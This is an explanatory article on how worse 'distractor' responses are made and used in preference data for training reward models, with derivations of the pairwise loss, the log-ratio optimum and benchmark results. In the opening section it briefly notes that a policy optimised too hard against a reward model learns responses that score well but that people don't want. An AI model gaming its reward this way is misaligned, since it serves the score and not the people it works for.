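# AI-Generated Distractor Responses in Preference Data for Reward Models

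## Reward models and why their training data needs worse responses

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train a language model, or to pick the best of its several answers to a prompt. The reward model learns from comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and training raises the score of the better response relative to the worse one. The worse response, called the distractor, can be, for example, a randomly picked answer to another prompt, the output of a weaker model, or text that a language model was asked to make plausible but flawed.

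### From preferences to a tuned model

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush and then continues with Florida politics, gambling law and facts about the calendar. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common remedy, which Lambert describes in three steps. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with answers. They then collect preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model, called the policy in this role, against the reward model's scores.

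During that last step, the policy writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because the score only approximates what people want, and a policy optimised too strongly for it will learn to produce responses that score well but that people don't want. Best-of-N sampling uses the same scores without changing the policy's weights. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

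Some tasks don't need a reward model. A program can check the answer to an equation or run code against tests, and reinforcement learning can use the result directly. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that general-purpose tasks have no such automatic check, so tuning for them still depends on a learned reward.

### The loss on a pair

A preference pair for the prompt "At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Everest?" could consist of a chosen response and a distractor. The chosen response is "About 70 °C, because the air pressure there is roughly a third of that at sea level." The distractor is "100 °C, because the boiling point of water is a constant."

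The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y. To get from two numbers to a preference, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

P(chosen beats distractor) = exp(r(x, chosen)) / [exp(r(x, chosen)) + exp(r(x, distractor))] = σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, distractor))

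Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, distractor))

Suppose the reward model gives the Everest answer of 70 °C a score of 1.5 and the answer of 100 °C a score of 0.5. The margin is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the margin is −1 and the loss is 1.31. A model that scores both answers equally has a loss of log 2, or 0.69, and a margin of 3 reduces the loss to 0.05.

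The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 1.5 and 0.5. A good response on its own therefore contributes nothing, because there is no second score to subtract. The distractor also determines which difference between the responses the model has to detect to reduce the loss.

### Ranked sets

Annotators can also rank more than two responses. A ranking of k responses contains k(k−1)/2 pairs, because each response can be paired with every one below it. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Many of these pairs share responses, and the reward model overfitted when the developers shuffled them separately into the training data. They instead put all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch and averaged their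 losses. If the data identify the best response but don't rank the others, they provide only k−1 pairs.

The Plackett-Luce model is an alternative that scores the whole ranking at once. Number the responses from best (y₁) to worst (yₖ). The likelihood of the ranking is then a product with one factor for each position i:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ yₖ) = ∏ᵢ [ exp(r(x, yᵢ)) / Σ_{j ≥ i} exp(r(x, yⱼ)) ]

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking of k responses as the result of repeatedly choosing the best remaining response. With three responses scored 2, 1 and 0, the probability of the first choice is 0.67, the second is 0.73 and the last is always 1. Their product, the likelihood, is 0.49, and the loss, its negative logarithm, is 0.72. With two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. The Starling reward models, an early open family, used a loss of this kind, but Lambert reports that no variant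 of the pairwise loss has become standard practice.

### Where the word "distractor" comes from

The term "distractor" comes from multiple-choice testing. Feng, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Automated Distractor Generation for Math Multiple-choice Questions via Large Language Models*, call the question the stem, the right option the key and the wrong options the distractors. One of their items asks pupils to write 35 as a fraction of 80 in its simplest form, and the key is 7/16. A pupil who forgot to simplify would choose 35/80, but nobody would choose 900, so the teacher would learn nothing from including it. A good distractor matches a mistake that real students make, so it separates those who have the skill from those who lack it.

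Writing good distractors is hard even for teachers, who sometimes run out of plausible errors and fill the last slot with a placeholder that almost no pupil selects. Feng and colleagues found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote mathematically valid distractors but were poor at anticipating pupils' errors. The worst method was to sample wrong answers from a model trained to solve the problems. Under 4% of these matched the teachers' distractors, compared with 39% when ChatGPT was first given three similar questions with their distractors. Those models are now old, but it is still true that a wrong answer is useful when it is one that the pupil would give or, in the case of a reward model, one that the policy would give.

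Unlike a distractor in a test, which must be wrong, a distractor in preference data only has to be worse than the chosen response. Both responses in a pair may be correct, or both mistaken, and the reward model can still learn from the comparison. This makes errors harder to spot. A test writer can easily verify that 35/80 is not in simplest form, but it is harder to verify that one condolence letter is worse than another. Some distractors, called false negatives, turn out to be as good as the chosen response or better.

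### Judged labels and labels by construction

With a judged label, a person or a model reads both responses and picks the better one. Human annotators often mark their choice on a five- or eight-point scale, from strong preference for A to strong preference for B, but developers usually keep only which response was preferred, not how strongly. Another method is to rate each response separately and pair the top-rated one with a randomly chosen lower-rated one, as in the UltraFeedback dataset.

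A label by construction doesn't require comparing the responses, because how they were generated determines which one is preferred. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. A developer prompts a model once with that constraint and once without it. The poem written under the constraint becomes the chosen response, the other becomes the distractor, and the stored prompt includes the constraint. A similar method works for mathematics, where a program checks each solution separately and any correct solution can be ranked above any incorrect one.

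One reason to construct worse responses is that human preference data is expensive. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. A small contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000 and can run for six weeks, and teams can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones.

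Human comparisons also become outdated. Annotators compare the outputs of a particular model, and the next version will write differently and make different mistakes. Developers therefore want on-policy data, which come from the current model, or at least data from a similar model, so they have to pay for new comparisons as the model changes. Meta collected preferences for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Developers who use a set procedure to construct pairs can instead rerun it on the new model.

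AI judges remove most of the cost but introduce a different kind of error. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while synthetic data have low noise and high bias. Polling several judges gives limited help because their errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.42 between the errors of frontier judges from different companies on one standard set of pairs, so agreement among three of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges. Labels assigned by construction need no judge, but they are correct only if the generation method produces responses of the intended quality. If a model asked for a bad answer writes a good one, the pair goes into training with the wrong label.

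### How researchers measure a reward model

The most direct measure of a reward model is its accuracy on held-out human preferences, meaning how often it gives the higher score to the response that the annotator chose. Random guessing gets 50%, and no model gets near 100% because annotators disagree. Wang and colleagues cite an agreement rate of only about 63% between annotators on Anthropic's widely used helpful-and-harmless data, and *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling for such test sets between 60 and 70%.

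The true ceiling on accuracy is probably somewhat higher than the rate at which annotators agree. If each annotator independently sides with the majority view about 75% of the time, two of them will agree 63% of the time, but a model that always predicted the majority view would score about 75%. The best models in the *RewardBench* results also scored roughly 75% on older human-preference sets, so a gain of a point or two at that level is hard to interpret.

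Benchmarks avoid the problem by using pairs with a checkable reason for the ranking, such as a bug in one of two programs. RewardBench (Lambert and colleagues, 2024) was the first benchmark of this kind for reward models, with sections on chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The best open model it listed scored 89.0%. RM-Bench, published later in 2024, varies the style of the responses independently of their content. Its hard items pair a plain correct response with a more elaborate wrong one, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives scores by level of difficulty. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaces pairs with one chosen response and three rejected ones, which lowers the chance level to 25%. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) starts with four responses to each prompt in different styles, then rewrites the prompt so that only one of the styles fits. The table gives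 a strong result on each benchmark, and its first row draws on *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

| Benchmark | Chance level | A strong result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 50% | 93.8% (Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B) | Chen and colleagues |
| RM-Bench | 50% | 82.6% overall, 70.1% on hard items (Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B) | *Patterning in Practice* |
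| RewardBench 2 | 25% | 84.1% (Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B) | Malik and colleagues |
| RMGAP, pairs | 50% | 70.0% (Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B) | Zhou and Li |
| RMGAP, best of four | 25% | 49.3% (best of 24 models) | Zhou and Li |

Scores on the original RewardBench are nearly at the maximum, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that a group of GPT, Claude and Grok judges also reached 93.3% on 400 of its pairs. A high score on RewardBench can also hide a serious weakness. The Skywork model in the first row scores only 67.3% on RM-Bench, and its successor scored 42.1% on the hard items, which is below chance.

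RewardBench 2 includes distractors made in different ways. For its Focus section, a language model slightly altered the prompts to produce off-topic rejected responses. The labels follow from this method, which Malik and colleagues checked without checking every item. The top model scores 98.4% on Focus but 66.3% on precise instruction following, where programs tested each response against a constraint such as avoiding the letter u. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, scored only 80.5% on Focus, and the Skywork training data seem to help with that section in particular, so the top model's score is not enough to conclude that constructed distractors are easy.

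The two RMGAP rows show how much the format matters. To pick the best of four responses, a model has to get three comparisons right. If it got each right with probability 0.7, independently, it would succeed 34% of the time. The observed 49% is higher because mistakes cluster on the same prompts. Newer benchmarks cover narrower areas. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) lists specialized ones for instruction following, images, retrieval, agents and law. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well models match an individual user's preferences, and no model scores above 76% in any domain.

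The remaining measure is the policy's win rate. Researchers select or train a policy with the reward model, then have a judge, usually another language model, compare its response to each prompt with a reference model's and pick the better one. The win rate is the share of comparisons the policy wins. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are common prompt sets. Win rate comes closest to what developers care about, but it also depends on the training algorithm, the starting policy and the judge's preferences, so it tests the reward model only indirectly.

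A reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts how well it selects the best of several responses much better than it predicts the quality of policies trained with it. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses per prompt on tasks including mathematics, coding and factual questions, and the results correlated at 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores. They also trained policies by PPO with 17 reward models. In that test, benchmark scores separated poor reward models from decent ones but did little to rank the decent ones, since models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Policies did markedly worse when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or was trained on a different range of prompts, even with some of the benchmark's top scorers. A benchmark gain alone is therefore decent evidence that a new kind of distractor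 improves best-of-N selection, but weak evidence that it improves policy training.

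## What a reward model learns from a distractor, in formulas

The pairwise loss determines how strongly a distractor changes the reward model at each point in training and which scores the model approaches after many pairs containing distractors. Both follow from a few lines of calculus and probability.

### How much each pair changes the model

Write m for the margin, so that the loss on a pair is −log σ(m). The derivative of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), and 1 − σ(m) equals σ(−m). The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is therefore

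−σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) / σ(m) = −σ(−m)

and the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the reward model's weights:

∇loss = −σ(−m) × [∇r(x, chosen) − ∇r(x, distractor)]

The factor σ(−m), the gradient weight, scales each training step. It equals the probability that the reward model currently gives to the wrong ranking.

| Margin | Probability of the labelled ranking | Gradient weight | Pairs that add up to one pair at margin 0 |
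|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 75 |

Suppose the distractor for the Everest question is a recipe for lentil soup. The reward model soon scores the correct answer above the recipe by a margin of 5, after which a hundred such pairs together contribute little more to the gradient than one pair on which the model is undecided. A distractor that answers 100 °C stays useful for longer, because the model has to represent something about air pressure before the margin can grow.

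The weight depends only on the margin. A distractor that the model scores 2 points above the chosen response gets a weight of 0.88, whether the model is wrong (a hard distractor) or right (a false negative). Selecting the pairs with the largest loss therefore collects mislabelled distractors along with the most instructive ones.

### The best reward is a log ratio

Suppose that, for a prompt x, chosen responses come from a distribution p(y|x) and distractors come independently from another distribution, q(y|x). The two sources might be a strong and a weak language model. Take any two responses a and b. Leaving x out of the notation, pairs with a chosen and b as the distractor occur at a rate proportional to p(a)q(b), and pairs with the roles reversed at a rate proportional to p(b)q(a). Among all pairs made of these two responses, a is the chosen one in a fraction

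w = p(a)q(b) / [p(a)q(b) + p(b)q(a)]

The average loss on these pairs is −w log σ(r(a) − r(b)) − (1 − w) log σ(r(b) − r(a)). Its derivative is zero when σ(r(a) − r(b)) = w, which means that the best reward model reproduces the frequencies in the data. Taking log-odds on both sides gives

r(a) − r(b) = log[w/(1 − w)] = log[p(a)/q(a)] − log[p(b)/q(b)]

The right-hand side is a quantity for a minus the same quantity for b. One scoring function can therefore satisfy the equation for every pair at once:

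r(x, y) = log[p(y|x) / q(y|x)] + c(x)

Here c(x) is any constant for the prompt x. The loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so the data don't determine c(x), and a response that scores 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another.

The formula has no term for quality, so a response scores well whenever the chosen source produces it more often than the distractor source q does. If q is a weaker model, the reward measures every difference between the two models, including how often they use particular phrases. If the distractors are answers to other prompts, the reward mostly measures relevance.

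*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) states the result for language models, with expert demonstrations as the chosen responses. The paper's own method uses two classifiers, one for answers to adults and one for answers to children. Each separates demonstrations by GPT-5.1 from responses by GPT-OSS-20B using eight features, such as length and helpfulness as rated by another model. On new prompts, a random demonstration outscored a random GPT-OSS-20B response 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children.

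The same scores were much less useful for choosing among 16 responses from GPT-OSS-20B. The top-scoring response beat a randomly picked one in 54% of the decided comparisons for adults, which is within the range of chance, and in 63% for children. Wiliński and colleagues suspect that the 16 candidates were too alike for any selection to help much, which may be part of the reason. The task had also changed, since the classifier had learned to tell models apart and best-of-N requires picking out the better responses of a single model.

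### Noise-contrastive estimation

The log ratio is older than reward models for language. In *Noise-contrastive estimation*, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010) wanted to fit statistical models, for example of natural images, whose probabilities they could compute only up to an unknown normalising constant. They generated artificial noise from a known distribution q and trained a logistic regression to tell the real data from the noise. The classifier's log-odds approach log p/q, where p is the distribution of the real data. Since q is known, adding log q gives log p.

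Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, extended the theory to outputs that depend on an input, such as responses to a prompt. They compared a classifier, which labels each output as real or noise, with a ranking loss, which trains a model to pick the real output from a set that also contains K noise samples. With K = 1, the ranking loss is exactly the Bradley-Terry loss on a preference pair. They proved that the ranking loss recovers the right conditional distribution for any K of 1 or more. Drawing more distractors per prompt from the same source thus makes the estimate more precise but does not change what the reward model is estimating. The classifier needs a stronger assumption because its score must also account for a separate normalising constant for each input, which cancels in the ranking loss.

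Reward modelling omits the last step of the original method, which is to add log q back. Usually this step isn't possible, because the probability of a distractor under a mixture of sources and prompts is unknown. The reward model's scores therefore still depend on the noise distribution, a dependence that the last step removes in density estimation.

The older advice on choosing noise therefore applies only partly to reward models. In *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012) recommend noise that resembles the data, because a classifier can distinguish very different noise from the data without learning much about the data's structure. That agrees with the table of gradient weights. They also show that noise from the data distribution itself gives reasonably accurate estimates. Such noise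 would be useless for a reward model, because if q equals p, the log ratio is zero everywhere and every response gets the same score. Useful distractors match the chosen responses in everything except the quality that the developer wants the reward to measure.

### A worked example

Suppose that responses differ in only two ways. They are correct or wrong, and they are formatted (with headings and bullet points) or plain. Chosen responses are correct 90% of the time and formatted 90% of the time. Distractors are correct 30% of the time and formatted 10% of the time. Within each source the two features are independent, so the log ratio is a sum of two terms:

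- correct: log(0.9/0.3) = +1.10, and wrong: log(0.1/0.7) = −1.95
- formatted: log(0.9/0.1) = +2.20, and plain: log(0.1/0.9) = −2.20

A wrong formatted answer scores −1.95 + 2.20 = +0.25, while a correct plain one scores 1.10 − 2.20 = −1.10. The best possible reward model for these data therefore scores the wrong answer higher. The pair counts confirm this. Among 10,000 pairs, about 243 have a wrong formatted response chosen over a correct plain distractor, and only 63 have the reverse.

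If the developer matches the formatting, so that 90% of the distractors are formatted too, both formatting terms become log 1 = 0 and only correctness affects the score.

| Response | Share of chosen | Share of distractors, unmatched | Reward, unmatched | Share of distractors, matched | Reward, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, formatted | 81% | 3% | +3.30 | 27% | +1.10 |
| Correct, plain | 9% | 27% | −1.10 | 3% | +1.10 |
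| Wrong, formatted | 9% | 7% | +0.25 | 63% | −1.95 |
| Wrong, plain | 1% | 63% | −4.14 | 7% | −1.95 |

Correct answers can score highest even when the shares do not match exactly. In this example, correctness outweighs formatting once more than 30% of the distractors are formatted, but formatting still adds to the score until the shares are equal.

Held-out accuracy would not reveal the problem. On new pairs from its own two sources, the reward model trained on unmatched data ranks the chosen response higher about 95% of the time, counting ties as half. The model trained on matched data scores 80% on its own pairs, because it has one clue instead of two. A developer who chose between the models using these figures would keep the worse one. Real reward models also learn surface cues that predict the chosen response in their training data, as *Patterning in Practice* describes for a widely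 used dataset.

The formula also gives a reason to use on-policy distractors. In reinforcement learning, the penalty for moving away from the starting policy is usually β times the KL divergence. The optimal policy multiplies the starting policy's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If β is 1 and the distractors came from the starting policy, q cancels and the tuned policy reproduces p, the distribution of chosen responses. If the distractors came from elsewhere, the reward changes the starting policy's probabilities by the wrong amount. Suppose the starting policy formats 90% of its answers, independently of whether they are correct, and the developer uses the unmatched reward from the example. That reward multiplies the odds of formatting by 81, from 9:1 to 729:1. The tuned policy formats nearly every answer, although only 90% of the chosen responses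 were formatted.

### Flipped labels and false negatives

Consider pairs in which one response is clearly better, but a fraction e of the labels point the wrong way, for instance because some distractors are false negatives. The average loss at margin m, measured from the better response to the worse, is

−(1 − e) log σ(m) − e log σ(−m)

Setting the derivative to zero gives σ(m) = 1 − e, so the best margin is

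m = log[(1 − e)/e]

The best margin is 4.6 with 1% of labels flipped, 2.2 with 10%, 0.85 with 30% and 0 with 50%. With no flipped labels it is infinite, so the margin keeps growing until training ends. At the best margin, the gradients from correct and flipped pairs cancel. With 10% of labels flipped and a margin of 2.2, each correct pair has a gradient weight of 0.1 and each flipped pair a weight of 0.9, but there are nine times as many correct pairs.

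Random flips shrink the margin but do not reverse it until they reach half the data, which suggests that rankings should survive a good deal of noise. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) supports this with an experiment that swapped between 0 and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. The average margin halved at 16% swapped labels for a reward model built on DeBERTa, a small text encoder, and at 33% for one built on Gemma-2-2B. Yet swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, a loss that few developers would notice.

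A rough calculation with the formula gives a result between those two figures. At the annotators' usual rate of agreement on these data, about 25% of labels go against the majority view before any swapping. The best margin is then log 3, or 1.10. Halving that margin requires an overall error rate of 37%, which results from swapping about 23% of the labels at random. Real pairs vary in how clear they are, so the match is partly luck, but the theory is evidently roughly right.

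Other experiments gave similar results. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.3% on RewardBench with clean labels and 75.7% when half of the training labels were random. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested 300,000 comparisons in which 33.6% of the labels differed from their noiseless versions. The scaling trend was the same as without noise, though the fit was slightly looser. The paper's theory predicts the trend for noisy labels only when there are more comparisons.

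The effect of a smaller margin depends on how the reward model is used. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so shrinking them uniformly does not change which response is selected. In reinforcement learning, halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so the policy moves less.

This assumes that the flips are unrelated to the content of the responses, which is rarely true of false negatives. If a model asked for bad answers tends to fail by writing short correct ones, then short correct answers will be common in q, and the log ratio will give them in particular a low score. Collecting more data with the same procedure will only reinforce this error.

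### When the distractor is an edit of the chosen response

A developer can also make a distractor by damaging the chosen response, say by changing one step in a proof. The two responses then share their length, tone and layout. To the extent that the reward is a sum over separate features, the shared features cancel in the margin, and the gradient acts only on the features that the edit changed.

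This differs slightly from matching the two sources. In the matched version of the example, some pairs have a formatted chosen response and a plain distractor, and equally many have the reverse, so together they push the value of formatting to zero. The two responses in an edited pair never differ in formatting, so edited pairs don't change that value. A reward model that already scores bullet points higher because of its other training data can keep doing so however many edited pairs it is trained on.

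The derivation of the log ratio no longer applies, because the distractor now depends on the chosen response. Ceylan and Gutmann (2018), in *Conditional Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalised Models*, worked out this case for density estimation. Write k(b|a) for the probability that the editing procedure turns a into b. The best margin is then

log[p(a)/p(b)] + log[k(b|a)/k(a|b)]

If the procedure is as likely to turn a into b as b into a, the second term is zero, so the reward becomes log p(y|x) plus a constant and no longer depends on the distractor source. Ceylan and Gutmann used small random changes with this symmetry. On artificial data concentrated around a ring, where ordinary noise fell mostly into the empty middle, their method reduced the estimation error roughly tenfold. The older method did better on simple Gaussian data, which ordinary noise already covered well.

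Deliberate damage is asymmetric. A model asked to insert an error turns correct proofs into wrong ones and almost never the reverse, so k(a|b) is close to zero and the second term is very large. Training then strongly pushes the reward model to detect the direction of the edit. If inserted errors tend to produce awkward sentences, the reward model may be able to do this just by recognising those sentences.

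In general, the second term also can't be written as one score minus another, and then no reward function fits all the pairs. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example in which A beats B 52.5% of the time, A beats C 52.5% of the time and B beats C 62% of the time. A wins both of its comparisons, but if all three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. The reward model therefore ranks B above A, because B's large win over C raises its score in every comparison. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) proves that if A tends to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, all at the same rate, the only consistent solution is to score the three equally.

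Edits also cause a practical difficulty. The bracket in the gradient formula is a difference, so it is small for two nearly identical responses, even when the model ranks them badly. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *When Distance Distracts* that the size of the update to the final scoring layer is exactly σ(−m) times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses. They derive a similar upper bound for the rest of the network. Among pairs with nearly equal margins, they measured larger gradients where the representations were further apart. Reasoning pairs, which often differ in a single error, had the smallest distances and gradients of any RewardBench category.

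Their remedy divides each pair's loss by this distance, relative to a running average. With a reward model based on Gemma-2B and 80,000 training pairs, accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning section rose from 75.4% to 80.7%, while the average over all sections rose by only 1.3 points. The weight does not depend on which response was chosen, so it does not change the optimum that a fully flexible model would reach with unlimited data. The gain must therefore come from how the weighting affects a model with limited capacity and limited training. On the hard items of RM-Bench, accuracy rose only from 29.5% to 32.5%, still well below chance.

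### What else the log ratio assumes

The derivation lets the reward take any value for any response, but a real model can only use differences it can represent. If the reward model in the worked example were too weak to recognise correct answers, its best score on the unmatched data would be +2.20 for anything formatted and −2.20 for anything plain, which is worse than before. On the matched data it would learn nothing, which is harmless. The classifier that Wiliński and colleagues built has this limit by design. It uses eight features, their squares and their products, and if the two sources have the same averages on all of these, it cannot tell them apart, even if they differ in other ways.

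The formula also assumes unlimited data. Lambert notes that developers usually train a reward model for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting. Margins therefore stop short of their best values, and an easily detected feature can have a larger share of the final score than the ratio predicts. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) define the estimation error from limited data as the trained reward model's loss on the true distribution minus the loss of the best model of the same type. They prove that adding synthetic pairs, made by slightly perturbing the internal representations of real ones, can reduce this error. The proof requires enough real pairs to begin with and synthetic pairs that become more faithful as the real data grow, so adding more constructed pairs does not guarantee an improvement.

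Weighting some examples more heavily can also change the target. *DiVeR* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, derives the same log ratio for a classifier that separates successful from failed behaviour, assuming equal numbers of each. Once the paper adds such weights to the training loss, it treats the classifier's score only as a way to rank candidates.

Finally, the two sources have to overlap. Gutmann and Hyvärinen's theorem requires noise wherever there are data, because nothing can be inferred about regions without noise. Preference data have the same problem when no distractor is good. The reward model then learns to score good responses above bad ones by a margin without limit, but no pair compares two good responses, so their order depends on how the model generalises. Its scores for responses that occur in neither source also depend on how it generalises, and a policy can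 easily start to produce such responses during training.

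## Random distractors

The easiest way to get a distractor is to reuse an existing response. A developer with a list of prompts and good responses can shuffle the responses so that each prompt gets an answer meant for another one, then label the original answer as better, without anyone writing or comparing responses. The label is nearly always right, because an answer about tax returns, for example, is rarely a better response to a question about Everest than the original answer.

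### How developers make them

A batch of B prompts contains B(B − 1) such pairs, because each prompt's response can be a distractor for every other prompt. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, apply this to mathematical text from web pages. They split the text into openings of 512 tokens and continuations of up to 1,024, then train a reward model to score the true continuation of each opening above the others in the batch.

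Another method is to damage a good response mechanically, by cutting off its end or reordering its sentences. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) do this with image captions in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. One of their programs reorders a caption's sentences and drops about 30% of them, another replaces the end of a caption with the end of a different one, and a third changes single words that describe colour, number or size. Making 22,000 pairs took 10 seconds on a single processor core.

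Mechanically corrupting a response often leaves a trace that is easier to detect than the fault it introduces. The shuffled captions were on average 69% as long as the originals and the spliced ones 82%, so a reward model can sort many of these pairs by length. Truncation always shortens the response, so every truncated pair has this problem. When Li and colleagues used only word swaps, which preserve length, accuracy rose by about 3 points on one benchmark and hardly changed on another. That version also left out captions of other images, so removing the length difference may not fully explain the gain.

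### Why the best reward measures relevance

As derived above, the best reward is log[p(y|x)/q(y|x)] plus a constant for the prompt. When the distractors are responses to other prompts, their distribution doesn't depend on x. It is p(y), the frequency of response y across all prompts, so

r(x, y) = log[p(y|x) / p(y)] + c(x)

Statisticians call the first term the pointwise mutual information of prompt and response. By Bayes' rule, p(y|x)/p(y) equals p(x|y)/p(x). Since p(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, it can go into the constant:

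r(x, y) = log p(x|y) + c′(x)

The reward therefore ranks responses by how well a reader could guess the prompt from the response alone.

Suppose the Everest question is one of 1,000 equally common prompts. Its chosen response is just "About 70 °C" 20% of the time, and four other prompts, such as one about brewing green tea, get that response equally often. Given only this response, the probability that the prompt was the Everest question is 1/5. Suppose also that one in 1,000 of the Everest question's chosen responses is "On the summit of Everest, water boils at 100 °C", which no other prompt receives. Given this response, the probability is 1, so its reward is higher by log 5, or about 1.6, even though it is wrong and 200 times rarer.

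Li and colleagues give a more general version, using a simplified model in which each response has a topic and is either correct or wrong, and the share of correct responses is the same for all topics and prompts. Correctness then contributes the same factor to p(y|x) and p(y), and the factor cancels, so a correct and a wrong response on the same topic get exactly the same reward. If the distractor is instead the original response with its correctness switched, wrong originals act like flipped labels, and the correct version scores higher as long as most originals are correct.

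In real data, quality and relevance overlap somewhat. Vague answers fit many prompts and often deserve the low score the formula gives them. But the formula also gives a low score to a stock refusal, which fits every dangerous request equally well and may be the best response to all of them.

### Evidence from dialogue systems

Developers of dialogue systems met this problem before reward models were common. They often used a ranker to choose among candidate replies, and usually trained it on true replies and random ones. *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation* (Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham, 2021) argues that such rankers learn to match content. A reply that shares words and topics with the conversation scores well even if it makes no sense. An example is an account of yesterday's anniversary party in reply to a question about next Monday's plans.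 Most real candidates are on topic, so matching content does little to separate good replies from bad ones.

Random replies are sometimes acceptable. Gupta and colleagues give an example in which one of the random distractors for a marriage proposal is "Yes of course it's a promise."

To fix this, they had GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, write distractors that were on topic but unsuitable. In the mask-and-fill method, they blanked out parts of a relevant reply, and GPT-2 filled the gaps after reading an unrelated conversation. A hotel guest's reply, for example, became praise for "the marriage". In the keyword method, they gave GPT-2 one to three keywords from the real conversation, or related words, and had it reply to an unrelated conversation. The resulting reply mentioned relevant things but answered the wrong conversation.

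Gupta and colleagues used DailyDialog++, a collection of everyday conversations, to train rankers based on the text encoder BERT. Each conversation had five random distractors and five from the method under test. They tested the rankers first against on-topic but wrong replies written by people, then against random replies. They also correlated the rankers' scores with 1,500 human ratings of replies that mostly came from dialogue systems.

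| Source of the five extra distractors | Accuracy, human-written test | Accuracy, random test | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replies | 77.8% | 89.3% | 0.30 |
| Rule-based edits of good replies | 77.2% | 88.6% | 0.32 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 84.4% | 87.7% | 0.31 |
| GPT-2, mask-and-fill | 87.5% | 88.3% | 0.34 |
| GPT-2, keywords and related words | 87.0% | 89.3% | 0.38 |
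| People | 91.2% | 88.0% | 0.35 |

The first test favors human-written distractors because people wrote its wrong replies under the same instructions. Correlation with ratings is the fairer comparison. The keyword method had the highest correlation, though 0.38 is still weak. Rule-based edits, which swap names and numbers or negate sentences, did not help on the human-written test.

The gains sometimes came with worse performance on random distractors. On a second dataset, PersonaChat, Gupta and colleagues measured the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the correct reply's position in the ranking. Mask-and-fill raised it from 0.820 to 0.871 when the candidates included a line copied from the conversation, but lowered it from 0.914 to 0.890 when all the wrong candidates were random. Content matching works well for rejecting random replies, so a ranker that relies on it less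 does slightly worse at that task.

### Answers to similar questions

A distractor found by search is a compromise between a random one and a written one. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) built training pairs from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers. They used six rules, numbered 0 to 5. Rule 0 ranks an answer with more votes above one with fewer. Rule 1 ranks any answer to a question above an answer to a similar question.

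To apply rule 1, they exclude near-paraphrases of the question using a similarity threshold set by hand, then find the ten most similar questions that remain. This gives about 40 distractors per question. They sample distractors in proportion to the votes each received, so that the distractors resemble popular answers in length, style and use of links. In the formula, p(y) becomes the frequency of a response among neighbouring questions. The reward still measures how specific an answer is to its question, but general knowledge of the topic is no longer enough to earn a high score.

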